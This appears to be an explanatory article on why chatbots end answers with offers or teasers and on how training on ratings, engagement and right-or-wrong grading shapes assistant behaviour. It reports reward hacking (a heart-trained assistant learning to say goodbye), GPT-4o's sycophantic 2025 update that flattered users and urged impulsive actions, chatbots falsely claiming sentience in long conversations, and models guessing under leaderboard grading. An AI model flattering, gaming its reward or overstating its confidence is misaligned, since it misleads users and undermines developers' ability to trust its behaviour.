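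The same statement also supports extending some inquiries. If a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

OpenAI's more formal rules are in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting users' ties to the wider world. According to OpenAI's summary, the section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A companion chatbot's plea for the user not to leave would plainly conflict with it, but a teaser about haircuts wouldn't. The most recent update, in August 2026, deals with teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, and OpenAI's summary of it doesn't mention closing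 offers.

It's natural to suspect that OpenAI wanted the extra messages, since it acknowledges that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it hopes they will subscribe. Vecchione and colleagues go further and describe chatbots in general as optimised for engagement. But their participants could only report how conversations felt, and couldn't see how or why a company had trained its models.

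An incentive isn't evidence that anyone acted on it. Training on user ratings or engagement, or a badly worded line in the hidden instructions OpenAI gives the model, could have produced the teasers without anyone asking for them. It also isn't clear that teasers helped OpenAI, since they bring in more messages, which cost money to answer, and they annoyed subscribers it wanted to keep. OpenAI promised a fix nine days after the Reddit discussion, which is consistent with either an honest mistake or a deliberate choice that had become embarrassing.

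### The case for closing offers

Wallbank thinks such prompts can foster dependency but grants that they have uses. An offer to turn a text into a table can save a student time, Wallbank notes, and education depends on dialogue that opens up new lines of inquiry.

Offers also let people know what an assistant can do. Someone who has just received a recipe for four may not realise that they can ask ChatGPT to adapt it for eleven guests, one of whom can't eat eggs. If ChatGPT offers, they can accept with a single word, and anyone who doesn't need the help loses only a second or two reading the offer.

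A closing offer can be the most efficient way to finish an answer. If one user in ten wants a shopping list with a recipe, including the list every time would make the other nine scroll past it, and never mentioning it would leave the tenth to write their own. An offer takes the nine very little time to read, and the tenth can get the list by saying yes.

This argument works best for new users. By the fiftieth recipe, a regular user knows that ChatGPT can write a shopping list, and the offer is clutter. The argument also doesn't justify teasers such as "the one life changing hack you might have missed", another example from the Reddit discussion, because people can't judge whether they want something that the response doesn't describe.

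### A test for the last line of an answer

One can judge a closing offer without knowing why the model made it. If the offered content belonged in the answer, the model should have included it. Otherwise, the model should make the offer only if it serves the user's question or the purpose behind it.

| What the user wanted | What the response offered | Better ending |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a wolf cut | To reveal a mistake that could ruin it | Name the mistake in the answer |
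| Why a baseball signing matters for the sport's future | To explain whether it harms competitive balance | Include this, because it's part of the reason |
| A written comparison of three phones | To turn it into a table | Keep the offer |
| 5/6 minus 1/3, for a test tomorrow | Ten practice problems | Keep the offer |
| 5/6 minus 1/3, for a recipe | Ten practice problems | Stop after "1/2" |

Hints for learners need an exception, since they leave out a step that belongs in the answer. A pupil has to work out the missing step, rather than just send another message as a user does after a teaser. This difference could help explain why clickable links in the Japanese study led to more questions without clearly broadening people's opinions, since clicking takes less thought than coming up with a question.

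The test won't settle every case, because people can disagree about how much belongs in an answer. When a user asks for two sentences, the model has to leave most things out, so it can reasonably offer a longer explanation. But some offers fail the test however much one thinks an answer should include. GPT-5.3 offered to explain why the baseball off-season had felt quiet, saying this was a signal about the sport's next phase. If so, the explanation belonged in an answer about baseball's longer-term outlook. Otherwise, the offer led the user away from the question.

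## What user ratings and engagement measures reward

ChatGPT's teasers may have come from the way OpenAI trained the model. Developers train assistants to get high scores, and a model can pick up any habit that raises its score, including ones the developers didn't intend. Some scores reflect people's opinions of a response, some reflect what users do after reading it, and others come from tests with right and wrong answers.

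### From choices to a score

People can't judge every response a model writes during training, so developers collect a sample of human choices and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The reward model scores each response separately, and training adjusts the model so that its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.

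Most developers turn two such numbers into a prediction with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *d* is response A's score minus response B's score, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is:

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

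*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used this formula for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each comparison, the reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the response the rater chose. Training minimizes the average loss.

Suppose raters compare two responses to the pupil's question about 5/6 minus 1/3, a full solution and a hint, and 70 percent choose the full solution. If the reward model predicts this choice with probability *p*, its average loss is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.76 when *p* is 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 when *p* is 0.7. At that minimum, by the Bradley-Terry formula, the full solution's score is higher than the hint's by *d* = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

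This calculation doesn't include what the pupil later learns. Even if every pupil who got the hint passed the next day's test and every pupil who got the solution failed, the gap would still be 0.85 unless the raters found out and chose differently.

The developer then trains the assistant on these scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical version, training maximises the average score minus a constant, β, times a measure of the drift. Fully maximising this quantity multiplies the model's original odds of giving the full solution instead of the hint by *e*^(*d*/β), where *d* is the solution's score minus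 the hint's.

If the model originally gave each response half the time, a gap of 0.85 has these effects:

| Strength of the penalty, β | Odds of the full solution | Share of full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| 0.25 | about 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

With a weak penalty, training on the choices of raters who disagreed with each other can produce a model that almost never gives a hint, though real training only approximates this idealized result. A reward model can also learn to score hints higher when a prompt mentions a test, but only if raters chose hints in such cases.

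### How it feels to be taught

A rater who has just read a response explaining how to subtract fractions can judge whether it is clear and seems complete, but it's much harder for them to judge whether they could subtract a different pair tomorrow. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested how well students judge their own learning in two introductory physics courses at Harvard.

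The researchers randomly divided 149 students between two rooms for two classes. In the first class, one group tried sample problems together before the instructor showed them the solutions, while the other watched an instructor solve the same problems. The groups swapped methods for the second class. Both methods used the same handouts, slides and solutions, so everyone eventually saw full answers.

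At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test. When they had tried the problems themselves, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than after a lecture but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also liked the lectures more. Training instructors to raise these ratings would have led them to lecture, even though students scored lower after lectures.

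Deslauriers and colleagues think a smooth explanation makes people feel they have understood, and that students mistake the effort of solving a problem for a sign of poor learning. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes more disjointed than the lectures. Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning more accurately, so beginners, who most need to know whether to continue, may be the worst judges.

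The study compared classes, not chatbot responses, and the instructors had made the lectures as fluent as they could. Ratings don't always favour finished answers either. The Turkish pupils with the hint tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't, and people in Melumad and Yun's experiments felt they had learned less from a summary than from web links. These results support the weaker conclusion that people's sense of having learned is a poor guide to how much they have learned. Someone paid to compare two responses has even less reason than a student to prefer the hint, because they won't be taking a test.

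Explaining the purpose of the effort may help. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start describing this research to students. By the end of the semester, over 65 percent said they felt better about the effectiveness of active learning. This result also reflects feelings, but those feelings affect ratings. An assistant could try something similar by telling the pupil, in one sentence, why it is giving a hint.

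An answer can also seem finished because it is long or confident. Nie and colleagues filtered their comparisons by differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer answers for either feature. This precaution suggests that Meta worried about length, but it doesn't show how much raters like it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human feedback rewards confident responses whether or not they are right, and that rewarding detail and confidence leads models to invent detailed falsehoods. Such an answer closes the question too soon for a user like Claudia, who believed the diet blog.

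### Training on hearts

The most direct evidence that ratings can push an assistant towards closure comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emojis, or "Love" reactions, that users of the Meta AI chatbot sometimes give its responses. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to use the chatbot in their second week.

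Only about one in 1,000 messages gets a heart. The researchers built a training set of a million examples, 10 percent of which had a heart, and trained the reward model to predict which ones did. They then trained three versions of the assistant on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

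| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | up 9.7% | up 28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | down 4% | down 16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions at the end of their responses. In one example, a user tells the assistant that their day is going badly. The original response ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The response with a higher predicted chance of a heart ends without that question and adds encouragement and a list of resources. In another, a user says hello and the assistant replies that it was nice chatting with them.

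The cause seems to be the timing of the hearts. Users often gave them at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. These people were probably leaving anyway. The reward model learned only that goodbyes and hearts go together, so training on its scores taught the assistant to say goodbye. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

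Length can't explain the extra hearts, since responses were only 1 percent longer with the smaller weight and 2 percent shorter with the larger one. The main change was a more cheerful tone. Losing some of the questions may not matter, because Han and colleagues counted lines such as "How can I help you further?", which a cook who already has a complete answer doesn't need. But a heart is an unusual kind of rating, and a reward model trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, or on choices between two responses, might not favor responses that say goodbye.

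### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favour agreeable responses.

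Before OpenAI released the model, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

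The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the increase in flattery, because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses and patterns of use. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and a test that counts them then shows an improvement.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, to add tests for sycophancy and to consider trials with volunteers before some releases. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training to steer the model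 away from sycophancy. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because it released several changes together, the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Good results on the usual tests also didn't prevent OpenAI from releasing a model that it withdrew within days.

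An AI that agrees with a user can close their question while prolonging the conversation. Someone who asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant and is told it's a brilliant idea may stop looking for problems, then spend an hour planning the menu with ChatGPT. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings from a single session overvalue responses that soothe people and keep the exchange smooth, and undervalue later outcomes. It describes assistants that keep an escalating conversation pleasant and moving when they should end it. Ratings therefore reward closing the user's question more reliably than ending the chat.

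### Rewarding people for staying

Companies can also reward an AI for what users do. *What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) compared such a reward with two others in a small experiment with a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. The robot gave directions to more than 1,400 groups and individuals over 12 days. It chose between slow, normal and fast speech and between concise and detailed answers, and gradually favoured the choices that had earned the most reward.

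In one condition, the robot was counted as successful if the visitor rated it at least 6 out of 7. In another, it was successful if the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye, and in a third, if the visitor and the robot exchanged at least two turns. None of these rewards required the visitor to find the right shop. The robot came to favor different ways of speaking under each reward. Some of the difference could be due to chance or to different visitors, since each condition had only 480 interactions and the researchers ran the conditions at different times or on different floors.

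Chai Research, which runs one of the companion apps in De Freitas and colleagues' study, had earlier rewarded continuation on a much larger scale. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid paying people to compare responses, so in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* they took their labels from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. The last reply in every conversation therefore counted as unengaging, whatever the user's reason for leaving.

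They trained a reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot, a fine-tuned version of the open model GPT-J, drafted four replies at each turn, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. This raised engagement without changing the chatbot itself.

In a 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with either no reward model or one of three. The first reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether they would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one, and the third whether they would do both. The test measured retention as the share of people still using the app on day 30.

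| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | up 23.6% | up 12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | up 3.6% | up 24.7% |
| Both | up 16.8% | up 30.3% |

All changes are relative to the group without a reward model. Rewarding continuation alone produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. The difference between the last two retention figures could be due to chance. Even if a company wants people to come back, making each conversation longer isn't necessarily the best way to do that.

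Irvine and colleagues were building chatbots for entertainment, and someone enjoying a story with a fictional character may well want it to continue. The same label would be perverse in an assistant that answers questions, because it would count the answer "1/2" as a failure when the cook closes the app and starts pouring milk. It would also count the hint about a mistake that could ruin a wolf cut as a success as soon as the user typed "yes". Conversation length also depends on more than a reply's content, since conversations became 6 percent shorter when the researchers delayed replies by two seconds.

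### Later engagement rewards

Meta's later work is more cautious about using behaviour as a reward. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, but used it only to help select training examples. They found behavioural data too noisy to be the main reward, so they relied on trained raters who chose the more engaging of two responses. The Bradley-Terry formula can therefore reward extension as easily as closure, depending on how raters are instructed to choose.

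Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much they used them, among those who used them at all.

Version 12 was the exception. In 70.7 percent of comparisons on conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's. That rate was unusually high, but the amount of use fell by 2.9 percent. Training had produced responses that scored well without being more engaging. Meta now treats a rate above 65 percent as a warning, so even a company that only wants engagement has to limit how far it optimizes for its reward model's scores.

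Researchers have also tried to reward return visits, which might be a better sign of quality than long conversations. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system whose score includes the predicted chance that a user comes back. Its experiments used simulated users to continue 1,500 real conversation openings. Between visits, people have time to find out whether the last answer worked, so a cook whose pancakes failed may not come back. But Claudia may never find out that she was misled about coconut oil, and the Turkish pupils with the plain chat didn't think they had learned less. People can also come back because a problem remains unsolved.

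Some chatbot behaviour that keeps people talking is bad for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people who exchanged messages with chatbots for months, in some cases tens of thousands of messages. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also predicted longer conversations. These are only correlations, since people who were already deeply involved may have prompted such messages. But a reward model trained to predict whether users will continue a conversation learns from such correlations, just as Meta's reward model learned to associate goodbyes with heart reactions.

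### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers also choose between models using tests with right and wrong answers, which don't depend on users' opinions or behaviour. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual grading pushes models to close questions they should leave open.

Most such tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10 percent chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Any chance of being right therefore makes guessing the better strategy, as it is for students in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that never invents facts and always signals uncertainty. A second model with the same knowledge that guesses when uncertain would score higher on most leaderboards.

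*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

The same right-or-wrong grading discourages clarifying questions. When the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion, such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A careful human assistant might have asked where the user had seen the abbreviation, but that question would also score zero.

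Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold, *t*, and tells the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

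This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) The model should then behave as follows:

| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |

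An error loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at a threshold of 0.9. A threshold of 0 is the same as ordinary grading, under which the model should always guess.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models from late 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They added a simple check in which the model answered twice and declined to answer if the two answers were inconsistent. Each pair of scores is without and with the check:

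| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Stated penalty of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check reduced errors but lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cared about leaderboards would have dropped it. When the researchers stated a penalty for errors, the check raised every score. Much of this reversal came from the penalty itself, since the check also helped all four models when the researchers deducted points without stating the penalty. Stating it had a separate benefit, raising GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. But with a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models still guessed so often without the check that they would have scored higher by never answering.

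Developers can apply a similar idea during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model state its confidence with each answer, and subtracts a Brier score from the reward for being right. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if the model was 90 percent confident, but only 0.04 if it was 20 percent confident. The method improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results.

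An assistant still has to decide how sure it must be before answering a particular user. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold, and that some errors are more harmful than others. A made-up acronym usually matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out partial answers. Saying "I don't know" leaves a question open without helping the user pursue it.

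### The same response under different scores

Applied to the cook, the pupil and Claudia, the scores come apart:

| Response | Opinion given at once | Reward for continuing | Right-or-wrong grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1/2", to the cook | Good | None, because the cook leaves | Full marks |
| A hint, to the pupil | Probably worse than for the full solution | Full, if the pupil replies | None, because it isn't an answer |
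| A confident false claim about coconut oil, to Claudia | Good, if she believes it | None, if she leaves satisfied | None |

Immediate ratings tend to favour closure, and engagement rewards favour extension, but neither measures whether the inquiry went well. The cook and Claudia both give a good rating and leave in the same way, although only the cook has what they came for. Right-or-wrong grading distinguishes those two cases but gives no credit for the pupil's hint. The scores could be combined, along the lines of Han and colleagues' mixture of rewards, and some researchers instead reward how a whole conversation turns out. But if a company simply balanced ratings against engagement, its assistant could be about right on average and still give the cook a lesson and the pupil only the answer, "1/2".

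## Which questions from a model keep people thinking

A company that rewards its assistant whenever the user writes back can give the same score to "Would you like me to continue?" and "What assumption are you making here?" People can accept an offer without thinking, but they have to examine their own reasoning to say what they are assuming. Researchers who want to know which questions keep people thinking need to sort questions by what the user has to do to answer them.

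Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, sort assistants' questions into twelve kinds:

| Group | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-oriented | Information-gap | "What problem does it solve?" |
| | Causal-explanatory | "Why did this happen?" |
| | Exploratory broadening | "What else might explain this?" |
| | Reflective-metacognitive | "What assumptions are you making?" |
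| | Perspective-taking | "How might they interpret this?" |
| | Counterfactual-hypothetical | "What if the context changed?" |
| Other | Context request | "What topic should this be about?" |
| | Clarification repair | "What do you mean by X?" |
| | Task management | "What format should I use?" |
| | Engagement maintenance | "Would you like me to continue?" |
| Problematic | Privacy probing | "Can you share personal details?" |
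| | Leading or steering | "Isn't this clearly best?" |

The researchers use "model curiosity" to mean the asking of curiosity-oriented questions, not a feeling in the model. Most clarifying questions count as context requests, clarification repair or task management, and closing offers count as engagement maintenance.

It's hard to separate information-gap questions from context requests. If a model asks an inventor "What problem does it solve?", the question might lead the inventor to rethink the product, or the model might only need the answer to write a line for an advert. Borah and colleagues count the question as curiosity-oriented if it is about something missing from the user's topic or reasoning, and as a context request if the model only needs the reply to do its task. Their totals depend on this judgement, because information-gap questions were among the most common kinds of curiosity-oriented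 question.

### Finding the questions in chat logs

Borah and colleagues used four public collections of conversations. WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT contain people's exchanges with chatbots. In OASST1, which serves as a comparison, people wrote the assistant's replies too.

A simple program extracted sentences with a question mark or a phrase such as "would you", and dropped obvious false hits such as questions inside code. GPT-5 mini then used the user's previous message and the full response to classify whether each candidate was a question to the user and, if so, what kind. Many candidates failed this test because they came from fiction or quizzes the user had requested, such as a story in which a character asked "What should we do now?"

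| Collection | Candidate questions | Real questions | Curiosity-oriented | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 75,543 | 50,989 | 19,755 | 39% |
| LMSYS | 202,552 | 159,918 | 33,938 | 21% |
| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 21,462 | 6,190 | 29% |
| OASST1 | 3,704 | 3,116 | 876 | 28% |

Borah and colleagues report that 17 to 28 percent of all questions were curiosity-oriented, but their counts come close to that range only if one includes the candidates that GPT-5 mini rejected as not being real questions. Among real questions alone, the share was 21 to 39 percent, still a minority.

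Three people checked GPT-5 mini's labels on 260 candidates. They agreed with the labels 87 percent of the time on whether a question was real, 92 percent on whether it was curiosity-oriented and 88 percent on its kind. On the 20 candidates that all three labelled, they agreed with one another about curiosity 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini's labels therefore seem about as reliable as a person's, though 20 candidates is a small sample.

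The chatbots in these logs are older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, so the shares don't describe what people see today. How often a model asks curiosity-oriented questions also depends on its instructions. In a pilot, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini 80 messages for which a question might have helped. About 1 percent of its responses contained a curiosity-oriented question when they told it to answer directly, 53 percent when they told it to ask questions if needed, and 84 percent when they encouraged curiosity-oriented questions. With the "if needed" instruction, 96 percent of responses contained a question of some kind, so developers can't count on that wording to keep questions rare.

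### What users wrote next

Models tend to ask curiosity-oriented questions when users are already reasoning. In WildChat, about 70 percent of the questions that followed a user's argument were of this type. These users would probably have kept reasoning whatever the model asked, so simply comparing users' next messages after different types of question would be misleading.

To make the comparison fairer, Borah and colleagues paired each curiosity-oriented question with one from the "other" group, from the same model family and on the same broad topic. They chose the closest match on features such as the length of the user's previous message, the number of questions in it and how far the conversation had got. They then compared the users' next messages. For every row below except the one on messages judged curious, they also adjusted for remaining differences in these features.

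| Difference after a curiosity-oriented question | WildChat | LMSYS | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the next message | +11.3 | +5.9 | +3.3 |
| Expressions such as "why", "how" or "I wonder" | +0.17 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Messages that GPT-5 mini judged curious, in percentage points | +12.1 | +9.5 | +13.7 |
| Messages that asked any question, in percentage points | +2.0 | −3.5 | −1.8 |

Users wrote messages with richer content after a model asked curiosity-oriented questions, but they weren't consistently more likely to ask questions themselves. In OASST1, their messages weren't longer than those after other questions, and the share judged curious was only 1.5 percentage points higher.

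Some of the extra content may be there only because the question was harder. "What assumptions are you making?" takes more words to answer than "What format should I use?" This should affect GPT-5 mini's judgements less, because its instructions distinguished curiosity from merely answering the assistant. But its input also included the assistant's question, and an interesting question might have made an ordinary reply look curious.

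The matching also left sizeable differences between users. In LMSYS, users who got a curiosity-oriented question had already written messages about half a standard deviation longer than their matches had, while statisticians usually aim for a difference of less than a tenth. Adjustment can correct for message length, but not for interest in the topic, which the logs don't record. The estimated rise in expressions such as "why" was also largest among users who had used them most beforehand. Borah and colleagues therefore treat their results as associations, not as effects of the questions.

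Borah and colleagues found no clear sign that curiosity lasted. In a separate sample, they followed conversations for five more user messages. Users who had received a curiosity-oriented question were slightly less likely than others to express curiosity in the first three of those messages, about equally likely in the fourth and 1.4 points more likely in the fifth. All of these differences could be due to chance. They call the late rise encouraging, but the low start is more informative. In the matched comparison, users who received such a question were around 10 points ahead in their next message. This sample, which used a different model as judge and a broader definition of curiosity, showed no such lead.

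### Direct answers and interesting questions

Borah and colleagues also surveyed people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Each participant saw a handful of real user messages, with three possible responses to each. One message came from someone who wanted to change careers but feared regretting it. The direct answer advised comparing finances, interests, skills and opportunities. A second response offered "a straightforward answer". The curiosity-oriented response asked what would be hardest to give up in the current job and what a new career might make possible.

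The final analysis covers 50 participants and 230 judged items, and some messages went to several people. Participants most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural. But they more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the response that would make them more curious or more likely to continue.

Among the curiosity-oriented questions, people most often liked the reflective and exploratory ones. Counterfactual and perspective-taking questions also made people curious, while causal questions did worst. People were most open to questions when the user had a dilemma or was planning creative work or research, and least open when the user wanted an explanation. That makes sense, because someone who asks why bread rises gains little from being asked to guess the reason.

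The design makes it hard to say how strong the preference for direct answers is. Some people may have favoured the direct answer because it was always the first option, though this can't explain why they chose the last option as the most interesting. The direct answers also came from the old chat logs, while a much newer model wrote the questions, so people might have preferred a current model's answers even more strongly. Most importantly, participants had to choose between an answer and a question, but an assistant can offer both, for example by giving the career changer some advice and then asking what would be hardest to give up.

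### Can a model tell when to ask?

Borah and colleagues judge whether a question is useful separately from whether people preferred it. A participant's ratings count in a question's favour only if the participant picked it as the response most likely to make them curious or lead them to continue, thought the model should or could ask a follow-up, and didn't find the question burdensome or unsafe. The researchers labelled a question useful if at least two participants, and at least two thirds of those who rated it, found it useful. They used the same thresholds to label a question not useful.

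People found only 18 of 93 questions useful, even though the researchers had chosen many of the messages because a question seemed likely to help. People rejected 39, and the other 36 were ambiguous.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to separate the 18 from the 39. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a classifier ranks a random useful question above a random one that isn't useful. Guessing would give 0.5.

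| What the classifier used | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it always predicted "not useful") | 69% | 0.50 |
| The user's situation, such as a dilemma | 65% | 0.66 |
| The kind of question | 56% | 0.61 |
| The words of the message and question | 67% | 0.67 |

No classifier was more accurate than one that always predicted "not useful". The user's situation seems to have predicted usefulness better than the kind of question did, but with only 18 useful examples, the difference is weak evidence. Borah and colleagues present the test only as a proof of concept.

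A deeper problem with the definition is that it counts wanting to continue as part of what makes a question "useful", and a teaser can also make people want to continue. For example, a hint about a mistake that could ruin a wolf cut makes people curious, takes a second to read and needn't feel burdensome. To separate such hints from questions that improve thinking, researchers have to measure how well people think.

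### Questions and judgement

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which 204 people judged whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. Some got an AI's explanation of its assessment, some got similar information phrased as a question, and some got no feedback.

One of the statements, reproduced in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, is that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, because a British equality bill from 2010 was repealed. The AI's feedback is a question about whether the failure of one bill shows that other government actions would fail too.

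MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people who got questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people who got explanations or nothing. They were also keener to check further sources. This is better evidence than the chat logs, because the researchers controlled what each group saw and measured judgement as well as interest.

However, the AI in the experiment was always right, and its question pointed to the flaw. A vaguer question such as "Are you sure?" might not have helped. A pointed question from an AI that was wrong could also make people doubt a sound argument. And the experiment tested people's judgement with the AI's help, so it doesn't show that they would spot the next flawed argument alone.

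A later MIT Media Lab study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), examined unaided judgement. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot and rated them again, then judged new items alone. The chatbot could search the web and was instructed to persuade people of the right answer.

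People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help. When they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, mainly because they missed more fakes. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so fatigue or boredom could explain some of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session fell less, by 6.8 points, which could be chance.

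Rani and colleagues then had a language model label the chatbot's tactics in the conversations and correlated each tactic with people's accuracy on fake items. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive relationship, and 0 means none.

| What the chatbot did | Accuracy with the chatbot | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | −0.18 | +0.29 |
| Probed deeper over several messages | −0.12 | +0.19 |
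| Pointed out possible flaws in the image | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Asked how confident the person was | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Played devil's advocate | −0.56 | −0.24 |

When a model asked guiding questions, people were slightly less accurate during the conversation but more accurate afterwards. One would expect this if the questions made people do more of the thinking themselves. Similarly, the physics students learned more from attempting problems but felt they had learned less. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* draws a similar lesson for the public under the heading "The way the AI responded mattered".

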